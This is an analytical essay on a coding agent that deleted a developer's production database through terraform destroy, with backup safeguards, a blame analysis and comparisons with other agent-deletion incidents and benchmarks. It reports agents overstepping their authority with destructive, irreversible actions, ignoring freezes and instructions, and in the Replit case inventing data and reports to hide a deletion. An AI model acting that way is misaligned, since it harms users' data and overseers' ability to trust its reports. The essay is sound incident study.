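Monitoring can help a little. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* tells investigators to check whether a deletion request came before or after protection was turned off. An alert like this would probably be too late if an agent sent the deletion request a few seconds later. A check for unprotected databases is more useful because it can find the problem weeks before an accident. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* does this, and would also flag a restored database that someone forgot to protect.

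### Which safeguard to rely on

A reply in ooh's HashiCorp forum thread, *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, ranks three ways to stop Terraform from deleting a database. It puts `prevent_destroy` last because people can easily remove the line by accident. Its top choice is to run Terraform with credentials that lack permission to delete the database. Amazon enforces that limit, so a person can get past it only by deliberately running Terraform with more powerful credentials.

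The reply doesn't mention deletion protection, which probably ranks just below restricted credentials. Amazon enforces both, but the credentials Terraform uses can often turn deletion protection off. Doing so requires only permission to modify the database, which Terraform also needs for ordinary changes such as moving to a larger server.

In between, the reply recommends an automatic check of the saved plan. Here is one using `jq`, a tool for searching structured data:

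```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show -json tfplan | jq -e '
  [ .resource_changes[]?
    | select(.type == "aws_db_instance")
    | select(.change.actions | index("delete")) ]
  | length == 0'
```

It prints `true` if the plan leaves every database in place. Otherwise it prints `false` and exits with an error, so a deployment script can stop before `apply`. It also catches replacements, because Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation.

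Someone can forget to run the check, so the reply recommends it only where an automated system runs Terraform. The check would not have prevented the deletion on 26 February, when Claude ran `terraform destroy` directly. A team that already deploys through such a system should add it, but a solo developer is better protected by the two settings and restricted credentials.

### Copies that outlive the database

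The simplest way to keep a copy is to change what happens when Terraform deletes the database:

```
backup_retention_period   = 7
delete_automated_backups  = false
skip_final_snapshot       = false
final_snapshot_identifier = "example-courses-final"
```

These lines go inside the database's block and take effect only after an `apply`. The first matters because Terraform's default is 0 days, which means no automated backups. Grigorev evidently had a higher value. GitLab's engineer wanted the second so that the company could restore a database after Terraform deleted it by mistake. The engineer saw a case for fixing the value at `false`, because that protects people who have automated backups and doesn't affect those who don't. The engineer also saw a case for making `false` a default that users can change.

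With these settings, Grigorev could have started restoring his data at 11 PM without an expensive support plan. But the final snapshot and the retained backups would still have been in the same Amazon account, where the credentials used to delete the database could probably have deleted them too.

Grigorev also created backups that Terraform doesn't manage, including files in S3. He told Rootly that the main one comes from a nightly job that exports the latest backup to S3 as a set of files. A later `destroy` can't delete those files as long as the bucket isn't in the Terraform state.

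This sounds like RDS's built-in export feature, though he doesn't name the format. That feature writes Parquet files, a format for data analysis, and AWS's *Exporting DB snapshot data to Amazon S3 for Amazon RDS* warns that RDS can't restore a database from them, so the user has to convert them first. The export also omits some things, such as views, tables with a slash in their name, and tables with a space in a column name. Few of these are likely in a Django application, and Django can recreate the empty tables from the platform's code, so Grigorev's conversion script may only have to load the rows.

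For a small Postgres database, `pg_dump` is simpler. It comes with Postgres and writes a file that its companion program, `pg_restore`, can load into any compatible Postgres server. With invented names:

```
pg_dump --format=custom --file=courses.dump "$COURSES_DB"
aws s3 cp courses.dump s3://example-backups/courses.dump
```

The job has to run somewhere that can reach the private network. Its S3 credentials need permission to upload, but not to delete.

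#### Versioning and locks

Grigorev turned on versioning for his S3 backups, so earlier copies remain available after someone deletes or overwrites a file. An ordinary deletion only adds a delete marker, which hides the file but leaves its earlier versions in place. A request to delete a particular version removes it permanently, so versioning protects against a careless command but not against someone who deliberately deletes every version.

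He also points out that nobody can delete a bucket without emptying it first. This saved some data in the AWS re:Post case, where Terraform deleted the database but failed to delete the S3 buckets because they still contained files. The protection is weak, though, because Terraform's optional `force_destroy` setting empties a bucket before deleting it.

S3 can also lock each version of a file for a fixed period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete a locked version. An administrator's credentials would normally include that permission, and the S3 console sends the bypass request automatically. In compliance mode, not even the account owner can delete the version or shorten the lock. The only way to delete the version early is to close the AWS account.

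This command locks every new file in a bucket for 30 days, provided that versioning is on:

```
aws s3api put-object-lock-configuration \
  --bucket example-backups \
  --object-lock-configuration '{
    "ObjectLockEnabled": "Enabled",
    "Rule": {"DefaultRetention":
      {"Mode": "COMPLIANCE", "Days": 30}}}'
```

In compliance mode, the owner has to pay to store each nightly file for a month, even a far too large one uploaded by mistake, and can't remove a student's personal data from a locked backup before the month is over. AWS sensibly suggests trying a short lock in governance mode first. For a database of this size, 30 days of compliance locks would probably cost little and would protect against almost anything an agent could do with Grigorev's credentials.

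#### Another region or another account

Automated backups copied to a second Amazon region remain after the database is deleted, so they would have been enough to restore it on 26 February. But both regions belong to the same account, so credentials that work in both can delete both sets of backups.

Keeping the copies in a separate account can protect them from someone using the original account's credentials, depending on the permissions. AWS's example for exporting a snapshot to a bucket in another account gives the exporting account's role the permission `s3:DeleteObject*`, which includes permanently deleting old versions. Anyone who copies the example and lets an agent use that role allows the agent to delete the backups in both accounts. An upload-only role or a compliance lock would prevent the agent from deleting the exported copies.

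The next table separates the accident that happened from a worse one, in which an agent uses an administrator's credentials to delete anything it can find:

| Copy | After `terraform destroy` | After misuse of the same credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Automated backups with default settings | Gone | Gone |
| Final snapshot or retained automated backups | Survives | Can be lost |
| Automated backups in a second region | Survives | Can be lost |
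| S3 files outside Terraform, with versioning | Survives | Can be lost, if someone deletes each version |
| The same files with a governance lock | Survives | Can be lost, if the credentials can bypass the lock |
| The same files with a compliance lock | Survives | Survives until the lock expires, unless someone closes the account |
| Files in another account | Survives | Survives, if the credentials can't delete there |

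### The nightly restore test

Grigorev admits that he had relied on backups he assumed existed and had never fully tested restoring them. In the March post he describes an automated test that runs every night:

1. At 2 AM, RDS makes its usual automated backup.
2. At about 3 AM, a program on Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand, builds a new database from that backup. This takes 20 to 30 minutes.
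3. A second Lambda program connects to the new database and runs a simple query, such as `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM email`.
4. If the query works, the workflow stops the new database but keeps it.
5. The workflow then deletes the copy from the previous day.

Step Functions, another Amazon service, runs the steps in order. AWS has described an open-source tool called Trapheus that restores RDS databases with the same two services, so Grigorev's design is not unusual.

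Stopping the copy avoids most of its cost, because AWS charges for a stopped database's storage and backups but not its running time. According to AWS's *StopDBInstance*, a stopped database restarts by itself after seven days. Each copy normally lasts one day, but if the nightly job failed and nobody noticed for a week, the last copy would restart and AWS would charge for its running time.

A successful test shows that the backup exists, that RDS can build a database from it, and that a program can read at least one table. Grigorev had no such evidence before the deletion. The test doesn't show that the data is complete or recent. A count of zero would pass if the program checks only that the query runs, and Grigorev doesn't say whether the program also checks the count. A better check would compare the count with the previous night's and look at the time of the newest submission. The test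 also doesn't show that the website works with the restored database, or that anyone can rebuild a database from the separate files in S3.

The test also would not have warned him that RDS could delete the automated backups along with the database, as it did on 26 February. It restores an automated backup while the original database still exists, so it could have passed every night for two years without exposing the problem. To discover it, he would have had to delete a test database and then look for its backups.

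The stopped copy itself would have helped, though. A Lambda function creates it, so it isn't in the Terraform state and `destroy` would not have deleted it. Grigorev also chose this design so he could send the site's traffic to the copy if production went down. According to AWS, the copy keeps its own network address when it starts, so he would have to point the application there. On 26 February he would also have had to rebuild the application's servers.

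The copy would have been 21 hours old by 11 PM, and students had homework due that weekend. With retained automated backups, he could have restored the database to within minutes of the deletion, after waiting perhaps half an hour for RDS to build it. For a course platform, losing less data is usually worth the wait. The standing copy is more useful as a fallback if the automated backups are gone.

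The workflow also introduces a risk, because a program now deletes a database every night unsupervised. A mistake in choosing the old copy could make it try to delete production. Deletion protection on the production database guards against this, as does allowing the program to delete only databases whose names mark them as test copies.

Grigorev gave Rootly a different description of his backups. He described the nightly export to S3 and a script that rebuilds the database from those files on his own computer, where he also experiments with real data. He didn't mention the stopped copy or the counting query, perhaps to keep the answer short or because he had replaced them with the export. Rebuilding the database locally tests the S3 files, which the workflow in the post doesn't do, but only when he runs the script. It also puts students' records on a computer where a coding agent may be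 working.

### What each safeguard would have changed

A solo developer should first add `prevent_destroy`, deletion protection and the retention settings, which takes a few minutes. A nightly backup file in a locked bucket should come next, because it covers mistakes that the settings don't, such as someone deleting rows. The restore test takes the most work to build, and restoring a backup by hand every few months would give much of the same assurance.

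The table applies each safeguard on its own to the `terraform destroy` of 26 February, when recovery took about 23 hours:

| Safeguard | Outage prevented | Data kept | Recovery time shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prevent_destroy` | Yes, if the line is in the configuration | All of it | No recovery needed |
| Deletion protection | No | All of it | Yes, to the time needed to rebuild the servers |
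| Credentials that can't delete the database | No, if they can delete the servers | All of it | Yes, to the time needed to rebuild the servers |
| Final snapshot | No | Everything up to the deletion | Yes, to the time needed to rebuild the servers and restore the snapshot |
| Retained automated backups | No | Everything up to a few minutes before the deletion | Yes, about the same as with a final snapshot |
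| Automated backups in a second region | No | Nearly everything | Yes, but moving the data back may add time |
| Nightly files in S3, outside Terraform | No | Everything up to the last export | Yes, but converting the files may add time |
| Versioning or a lock on those files | No | No more than the files alone, since nobody tried to delete them | No further gain |
| Nightly restored copy, kept stopped | No | Everything up to 2 AM | Yes, with no wait for RDS to build a database |

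## Judging where the fault lay

Grigorev was responsible for setting up most of the missing safeguards, and he writes in the March post, "This incident was my fault." He had let the agent run Terraform for him, trusted backups he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. He told Rootly that he didn't think Claude was to blame, and that the real problem was a process that let it reach production at all. He suspects he is still overconfident about his Terraform skills.

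His announcement on X gave a different impression. According to the copy in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, it began "Claude Code wiped our production database with a Terraform command". The newsletter's title began "How I Dropped". In the Hacker News thread about the announcement, copied on frontpage, andrewstuart told Grigorev that he had wiped the database himself and that Claude was just a tool. codegeek called "AI did it" the new "Dog ate my homework". happytoexplain replied that Grigorev was describing his own mistakes so that others could avoid them. That description fits the newsletter post, but the announcement on X was easy to read as blaming Claude.

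Grigorev's confession doesn't settle where the fault lay. He teaches engineers to build AI systems, so he has some reason to judge the tools leniently. He can also be responsible for his own system without having made every mistake in it.

### Negligence that needed no AI

Many commenters thought the fault had little to do with the agent. groby_b listed the failures, including the unmanaged state file, the untested restore and the lack of any control over production changes, and said that none of them depended on AI. moralestapia would have fired Grigorev and sued him for damages. inhumantsar was astounded that someone who sells engineering courses had missed precautions that anyone could learn by skimming Terraform's documentation. In a third Hacker News thread, vanburen's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including database* (2026), mannyv said that accidents like this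 are easy to cause with Terraform and shared infrastructure, without AI.

Some of the accusations aren't supported by the known facts. throwawaypath wrote that there was no backup strategy, but RDS was backing up the database every night. nine_k wrote that Grigorev had rejected several warnings from Claude, and compared him to the Chernobyl operators who disabled their safety systems. Grigorev's accounts mention only one such warning, the advice to keep the two projects separate, and don't mention anyone warning him about `destroy`.

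The negligence view also doesn't easily explain how the wrong state file got into the folder, though Grigorev's carelessness does explain why nothing stopped the command. If he had done the cleanup by hand, he would probably have run `destroy` with the laptop's own state file and copied the production file over afterwards. He says he would never have done it in the opposite order. That is his own estimate, and he admits to overconfidence, but avoiding that mistake doesn't take much Terraform experience.

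### Trusting a tool that is usually right

levkk compared Claude Code to Tesla's self-driving, which almost works, so people take their hands off the wheel. sofixa recalled that Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had seen the same problem coming and decided not to put its cars on the road until they could manage without a driver.

Claude had given good advice about separate projects and had correctly worked out why Terraform was planning to create so many resources. So when it suggested `destroy`, Grigorev had good reason to think it understood the situation, and its explanation sounded logical to him.

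In dsr12's thread, dragonwriter argued instead that an agent acts just as readily when its supervisor isn't qualified to judge the work, and that relying on agents gives people fewer chances to learn. This explains only part of what happened. Grigorev couldn't have judged the risk to his backups because he didn't know that RDS would delete them. But he did know what `terraform destroy` does, and he misjudged that risk because he didn't know which state file was in the folder.

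bigstrat2003 replied to a similar defence of Grigorev that he was not susceptible to such accidents, because he doesn't let an agent use his command line. That would certainly have prevented this one. It also gives up most of what Claude Code is for. People who do use agents this way should expect their attention to slip, and plan for it.

### The agent as a subordinate

Tom's Hardware calls the agent "effectively a subordinate" and faults Grigorev for giving it wide permissions without limiting what it could do in production. In the thread on frontpage, rkuodys used the analogy of a junior employee, arguing that if a junior wipes a production database, the fault lies with whoever made that possible.

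Tom's Hardware adds that Claude, like a junior system administrator, could not be expected to understand what the second website meant. This is less convincing, because Claude had advised keeping the two sites apart and so had some idea of what was at stake. The article also says that Claude ran `destroy` in preparation for setting things up correctly, but in both of Grigorev's accounts it was trying to finish removing the duplicates.

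EdNutting argued that who was at fault depends on what people take Claude to be. If it is an ordinary development tool, this was user error. If it is a replacement for engineers, as EdNutting thinks the marketing suggests, nobody can defend what it did, because a senior engineer would have refused to work this way. tayo42 replied that managers overrule experienced engineers all the time. semiquaver pointed out that Claude had objected to sharing the infrastructure, and thought Grigorev would probably have overridden an objection to the deletion too.

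That last guess seems unfair to Grigorev. He overruled Claude to save a few dollars a month, which doesn't show that he would have ignored a warning that the next command would delete two and a half years of student records.

The comparison with a subordinate also has limits when it comes to consequences. In vanburen's thread, prymitive noted that people expect a human who deletes production to explain it and learn from it, and stop trusting anyone who does it twice, but may just shrug when a tool does it. true_religion answered that AI companies do face consequences, because stories like this one make people trust Claude less and may send them to a competitor. But those consequences fall on Anthropic, and only if customers hear about the accident and think the agent was at fault.

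### Terraform's and Amazon's defaults

phendrenad2 blamed nearly everyone: Grigorev, Claude, software engineers for making such a dangerous tool standard, and cloud platforms like AWS for being too complex. mrweasel, who had used Terraform heavily in an earlier job, called the state file "a fairly broken concept" and had seen Terraform propose deleting critical resources more than once. anonzzzies wanted Amazon to ask for a one-time code, sent to the account's owner, before deleting snapshots.

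The complaint about snapshots is the strongest of these, because a one-time code would have interrupted the deletion even with Claude in skip-permissions mode. Requiring a code would inconvenience companies that create and delete test databases automatically, but Amazon could let them turn the requirement off.

The case against Terraform is weaker, because it asks for confirmation by default and the auto-approve option turned that off.

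### How Claude behaved

Claude did several things right. It advised a separate project, announced `destroy` before running it, and told Grigorev plainly afterwards that the production database was gone. It was wrong to say that the data was completely lost, but it could not see the copy that Amazon still held.

Claude also did what Anthropic wants when it carried on with the shared project after Grigorev rejected its advice. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, that Claude can voice concerns about the way a user wants something done but should respect the user's decision. They don't want it to check in more than necessary on simple tasks, but they also don't want it to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if the user asks.

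The announcement was of limited use because it included the method and the reason but not what the command would delete. Claude was also in skip-permissions mode, so Grigorev might have had only seconds to object.

The main points against Claude are that it unpacked the archive over the state file in use and then ran `destroy`, apparently without checking what the command would delete. Neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions such a check or a warning that production was included. A log might show that Claude printed a list of what would be deleted and Grigorev missed it, but in that case Claude ran the command despite having the list.

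Claude Code's built-in instructions set a more specific standard. *Executing actions with care* is a third-party copy of one passage from version 2.1.32. According to *Claude Code*, the later version 2.1.50 came out on 20 February, so the passage was in use before the deletion. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, a fuller copy from a session with Sonnet 4.6, contains the same text. Grigorev's version is unknown, so Claude may have had slightly different instructions that night.

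The passage tells the model to ask the user before doing anything destructive or hard to reverse. Users can waive this by asking the model to work more independently, but it must "still attend to the risks and consequences". Skip-permissions mode arguably counts as a waiver, although it is a setting rather than an instruction Grigorev gave Claude. Even with no waiver, Claude did not need permission to check a list of what it was about to delete.

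The model should also not use destructive actions as a shortcut around an obstacle. Claude turned to `destroy` just after reporting that it could not finish with the AWS CLI. The switch was acceptable, though it looks like a breach, because deleting things was the task and the fuller copy encourages a blocked agent to consider other approaches. But before running `destroy`, Claude should have checked whether it would delete the same things as the AWS CLI commands.

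Claude was also in a better position than Grigorev to notice the problem, because it had unpacked the archive itself, and he neither knew this nor had reason to suspect it. If Claude used the standard `unzip` program, which normally asks before replacing a file, it must have either answered the prompt or turned it off. Claude may not have looked inside the archived state file, so it may not have realised what the swap meant, but its session contained a record of production's Terraform folder being unpacked there.

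### What a careful engineer would have done

A careful engineer would have unpacked the archive somewhere else and, before running `destroy`, compared Terraform's list of deletions with the duplicates already identified. The two would not have matched, because Terraform's list included a database that had existed for years, while the duplicates were about an hour old. The engineer would then have stopped and asked Grigorev about the mismatch.

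EdNutting thought an expert would also have made a backup first, or at least checked that the existing ones would survive. The check would have helped only someone who knew how RDS treats automated backups, while a manual snapshot would have worked without that knowledge.

Human engineers don't always take this much care. FireBeyond, who had "trashed production by 'hand'" in an earlier job, said that any engineer with a long career has run a command that caused problems. 8note argued in vanburen's thread that agents do about as well as professionals who work on production without oversight. bigstrat2003 disagreed, saying that most people recognise a dangerous command and pause to think. Grigorev doesn't fit that argument well, since he saw the command and didn't pause, but he thought the state file was a new one when Claude had replaced it.

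### Obedience, mistake or overreach

People who say that Claude only did what Grigorev told it to are describing an agent that obeyed a bad instruction. It could also have made a factual mistake, or gone beyond what he had authorised. The answer is different for the unpacking and for the `destroy` command:

| Description | Unpacking the archive | Running `terraform destroy` |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed a bad instruction | No, he asked only for a comparison | Hardly, since Claude suggested it and he at most agreed |
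| Made a factual mistake | Possibly, if Claude thought nobody needed the laptop's state file any more | Yes, if it believed the reason it gave |
| Exceeded its authority | Yes, a comparison didn't require replacing anything | Yes in effect, but probably not knowingly |

In vanburen's thread, wpm wrote that Claude Code has no agency and does what people tell it. pgwhalen suggested a better wording, "it may do what you let it." Grigorev's worst instruction was to put both sites in one project, but Claude didn't delete anything by following it.

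The `destroy` command fits what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, since nothing suggests Claude knew the state file listed production. The unpacking is closer to what the company calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of. Grigorev had not asked Claude to use the production state file.

Grigorev remembers telling Claude to leave production alone. If he did, the deletion violated that instruction, but Claude would not have recognized the violation because it had mistaken the production resources for duplicates. Such an instruction protects production only if the agent can identify which resources are in production.

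The request to see a list first is different, because Claude could have followed it without knowing which resources were live. If Grigorev made that request and Claude ran `destroy` without showing him a new list, Claude disobeyed him, and the deletion was more than an honest mistake. But he mentions the request only in the later interview, and that alone isn't enough evidence to accuse Claude of disobeying him.

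### Anthropic's share

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* names Anthropic as the system's developer and Grigorev as the person who deployed it, but does not divide the blame between them. It also lists Terraform and RDS among the "implicated AI systems", although neither is an AI system. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the harm to overreliance and insufficient safeguards, which is close to Grigorev's own view.

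Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic is "ultimately responsible for Claude". They say this to explain why Claude should trust the company more than it trusts users, so it is not a promise to answer for everything Claude does on a customer's laptop. But Anthropic trains the model and sells the agent, so it should take some responsibility for mistakes it can foresee. It had seen similar mistakes when its own staff used agents, and its internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database.

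In Anthropic's defence, Grigorev chose to turn off the approval requests, using an option with "dangerously" in its name. Anthropic is more open to criticism for how the model behaved once the approvals were off, since the company still instructed it to consider the consequences.

Anthropic had not responded to Nolan by the time her article came out on 18 March, and it doesn't appear to have commented on the case since. In its assessment of a later model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported that the model takes reckless and destructive actions substantially less often than Opus 4.7, though no one knows whether Opus 4.8 would have checked the state file that night.

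### Which single change would have prevented it

Each row changes one decision and leaves the rest of the evening as it was:

| Who | What they do differently | Is the data safe? | Does the site stay up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev | Puts the new site in a separate project | Yes | Yes |
| Grigorev | Checks that the cleanup is finished before mentioning the archive | Very probably | Very probably |
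| Grigorev | Stops Claude and asks for a new list before `destroy` | Yes, if he reads it | Yes, if he reads it |
| Claude | Unpacks the archive into another folder | Yes | Yes |
| Claude | Compares the `destroy` plan with its list of duplicates | Yes, if it notices the difference | Yes, if it notices the difference |
| Anthropic | Makes skip-permissions mode ask before `terraform destroy` | Probably not | Probably not |
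| AWS and HashiCorp | Turn on deletion protection by default | Yes, unless he has turned it off | No |
| AWS and HashiCorp | Keep automated backups by default | Yes, he can restore it himself | No |

The assessment in Anthropic's row is pessimistic because Grigorev would probably have approved the command unless the question named the production database. The changes in the last two rows require both companies because Terraform has its own defaults for these settings, so a change by AWS alone might not have affected a database managed by Terraform.

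Unpacking the archive into another folder would have been the easiest fix. It would have taken no extra effort or knowledge of RDS, so the immediate mistake was Claude's, and the people who say it was only following orders are wrong.

Grigorev still bears most of the responsibility. He couldn't count on an agent to choose the right folder every time, but he could limit in advance the damage a wrong choice would do. He had more chances than anyone else to prevent the loss, some of them days or years earlier, when he was under no pressure. In vanburen's thread, mrothroc suggested approving routine plans automatically and having a person read only those that delete something, which would suit Grigorev better than reviewing everything. Under that rule, on 26 February he would have had to read the `destroy` plan, which included his production database.

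## Comparing the case with other deletions by coding agents

Other people lost data to coding agents before Grigorev did, and several more have since. In most of the public cases, an agent with access to live data ran a command after misjudging what it would affect. Grigorev's case is unusual because he knew the command was coming and let it run, thinking it would delete something else.

### Five other incidents

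In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building a web app on Replit, a platform where users describe software and an agent writes it. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community for people starting subscription software businesses (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). He had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a news report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent then deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025), during a freeze that should have prevented any changes.

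Lemkin posted screenshots in which Replit's agent admitted ignoring an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). Grigorev remembers giving Claude much the same instruction. Lemkin also says the agent invented reports and user data to hide the deletion. When Grigorev asked, by contrast, Claude told him plainly that the database was gone.

Both agents were wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Jack Vanlightly recounts that Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered his data. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described the rollback feature, including that it covers database changes. After a deletion, it is better to check the provider's documentation than to rely on the agent's claim.

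The Amazon case is less clear. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025, after engineers let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of the report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error and says the interruption was brief, affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries.

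An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because broad permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it did.

The accident with consequences most like Grigorev's happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that in April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had been working on a staging task.

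At PocketOS, an AI agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the volume held both the production data and the recent backups. The agent used an access token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token could be used to delete volumes. The founder, Jer Crane, described 30 hours of chaos, but Railway helped recover the data.

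Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the agent saying afterwards that it should have asked first. The Verge advises caution because some of the details come from the chatbot. A model asked to explain its mistake can give a plausible but inaccurate account, so the record of its commands is better evidence.

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported losing personal files. OpenAI acknowledged "a handful" of cases, according to The Decoder, all in Full Access Mode without a sandbox. The model had tried to point `$HOME`, a variable that normally holds the location of the user's own files, at a temporary folder. It then deleted the real home directory. Here is one way that can happen, with an invented folder name:

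```
export HOME=/tmp/example-build
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If both lines run in the same terminal session, the second deletes the temporary folder. If the agent starts a new session between them, `$HOME` has its usual value again and the second line deletes the user's files. Grigorev's `terraform destroy` was dangerous in the same way because what it deleted depended on the state file.

A few weeks later, in early August, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 write access to a production database hosted on Supabase. According to summaries in the AI Incident Database, the agent ran an ordinary-looking migration command intended for a disposable test database, but the command ran against production instead. The developer complained that weaker models "never wiped my database".

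The table compares these incidents with Grigorev's:

| Incident | Task | Mistake | Did a person approve the deletion? | Access | Backups and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Build a web app, with changes frozen | Unclear | No | The live database | A rollback restored the data |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Make changes to a system | Unclear | Unclear, though engineers had let Kiro make changes | A role broader than expected | The service came back, after 13 hours by the Financial Times's account |
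| Grigorev, February 2026 | Remove duplicate resources | Used production's state file as if it listed the duplicates | He saw the command and let it run | Everything the platform ran on | Visible backups gone, but Amazon restored a snapshot after about a day |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Work on the staging system | Deleted production storage to fix a staging problem | No | A token more powerful than its owners realised | Recent backups gone, but the data came back with Railway's help |
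| GPT-5.6 users, July 2026 | Various | Confused the home directory with a temporary folder | No, users had given full access in advance | All of the user's files | Two developers reported irreversible losses |
| Supabase user, August 2026 | Work on the developer's own project | Confused production with a test database | Unclear | Write access to production | Unclear |

### What recurs and how Grigorev's case differs

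The agents often confused two things that looked alike or had the same name, such as staging and production, a test database and a live one, or a temporary folder and a home directory. The commands were ordinary and would have been fine with a different target. A migration is routine on a test database, and so is `terraform destroy` on a set of duplicate resources. A list of forbidden commands therefore offers limited protection.

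The agents usually had more access than their tasks required. PocketOS's agent was working on staging but could delete production. The Supabase developer's agent needed only a test copy but could write to the live database. Amazon itself blames a role that was too broad, and Grigorev's credentials were also too broad. Regardless of the agent's reasoning, limiting access would have prevented or reduced the damage in most of these cases.

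PocketOS and Grigorev also lost their recent backups in the same step as the data, so both depended on a hosting company to get the data back.

Grigorev had asked for a deletion, whereas in the PocketOS case, Crane's agent started deleting things to solve a login problem. A rule that agents may delete only when the user has asked for a deletion would have stopped Crane's agent, but Claude could have followed that rule and still destroyed the course platform.

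Grigorev also knew that `terraform destroy` was about to run and thought the command made sense, so he would probably have approved it if asked. If Cursor had asked Crane for permission to delete a storage volume in the middle of a staging task, the request would have looked strange, and he might well have refused.

Stories about "rogue" agents therefore fit his case badly. They fit Lemkin's better, since Replit's agent broke an explicit freeze.

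The security company Adversa AI found that users had turned off safeguards in perhaps half of the public cases it collected. Grigorev's case belongs in that half. So do the GPT-5.6 cases, because Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) says that none of the reported deletions happened inside the sandbox or with approvals on. Adversa also describes deletions that happened with the permission system enabled, so keeping it on does not prevent every deletion.

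### Why news reports can't give a rate

Adversa counted nine public cases between June 2025 and July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data or took down a live service. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many sessions people ran in those fourteen months and how many cases nobody reported. With nine million sessions, for example, the rate would be one in a million if every case became public, but one in a thousand if only one case in a thousand did.

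The cases that become public are not a random sample. Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev run businesses or communities and posted about their own accidents. The Amazon outage reached the press because people inside the company talked to the Financial Times. Someone who restores a test database in ten minutes has little reason to mention it, and a company that loses customer data has good reasons to keep quiet. The number of recoveries in the table is therefore not a reliable guide to anyone else's chances of recovering their data.

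The published facts are often in dispute. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether the December outage counts as an AI incident. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", although Crane later said that the data had been recovered. The monitor's summary of Grigorev's case contains a similar error, so counting permanent losses from these summaries would give the wrong number.

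The reports also don't show whether agents are worse than people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. That would be more persuasive with figures for how often its engineers make such mistakes with and without agents. People deleted production databases before they had agents. GitLab lost one in 2017, and *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) modeled some of its test tasks on that accident.

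### What benchmarks measured

In a benchmark, researchers know how many times the agent had a chance to go wrong. Ji and colleagues studied the weakness closest to Grigorev's case, acting on a target the user described only vaguely. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, and 32 versions of each request. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in isolated containers without asking for approval, and a program checked what they had changed.

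The tests covered the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, running the models Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. Depending on the combination, the agent changed the wrong thing or too much in 27% to 46% of all runs. In many runs it changed nothing, and among the runs in which it acted, the share was 56% to 68%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range without saying that it covers only the runs in which the agent acted.

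When the request identified one definite target, agents did exactly what the user wanted in 67.9% of the runs where they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, that rate fell to 8.6%. Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would have spread to shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5%).

But Claude may well have identified the duplicates correctly at first, so a vague request was probably not Grigorev's main problem. The indifference to damage is more worrying for him, because he was relying on Claude to be more careful around production.

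Unrequested deletions seem to be much more common when the task already involves handling files. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-source agents, smolagents and OpenHands, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen coding model. The agents deleted files without being asked in 8% to 24% of file-management runs, but in at most 0.5% of runs where they only had to write code. These are older models, but the large gap suggests that a cleanup like Grigorev's is a more typical setting for an accident than the staging task at PocketOS.

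The product around the model can matter as much as the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, wrote 500 harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding what the user wanted. One asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some junk and the only copy of a set of production credentials. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model in every case, the results were:

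| Product | Runs in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% |

Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low overstep rate to its habit of asking before it continues. This caution did not seem to make it less useful, since across the models they compared, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code completed 69.9%. The Claude Code figure is for runs without a permission check, which is how Grigorev was using it. The overstep rates are probably somewhat too high, because a person who rechecked a sample of 50 runs rejected about a quarter of the oversteps that the automatic scoring had reported.

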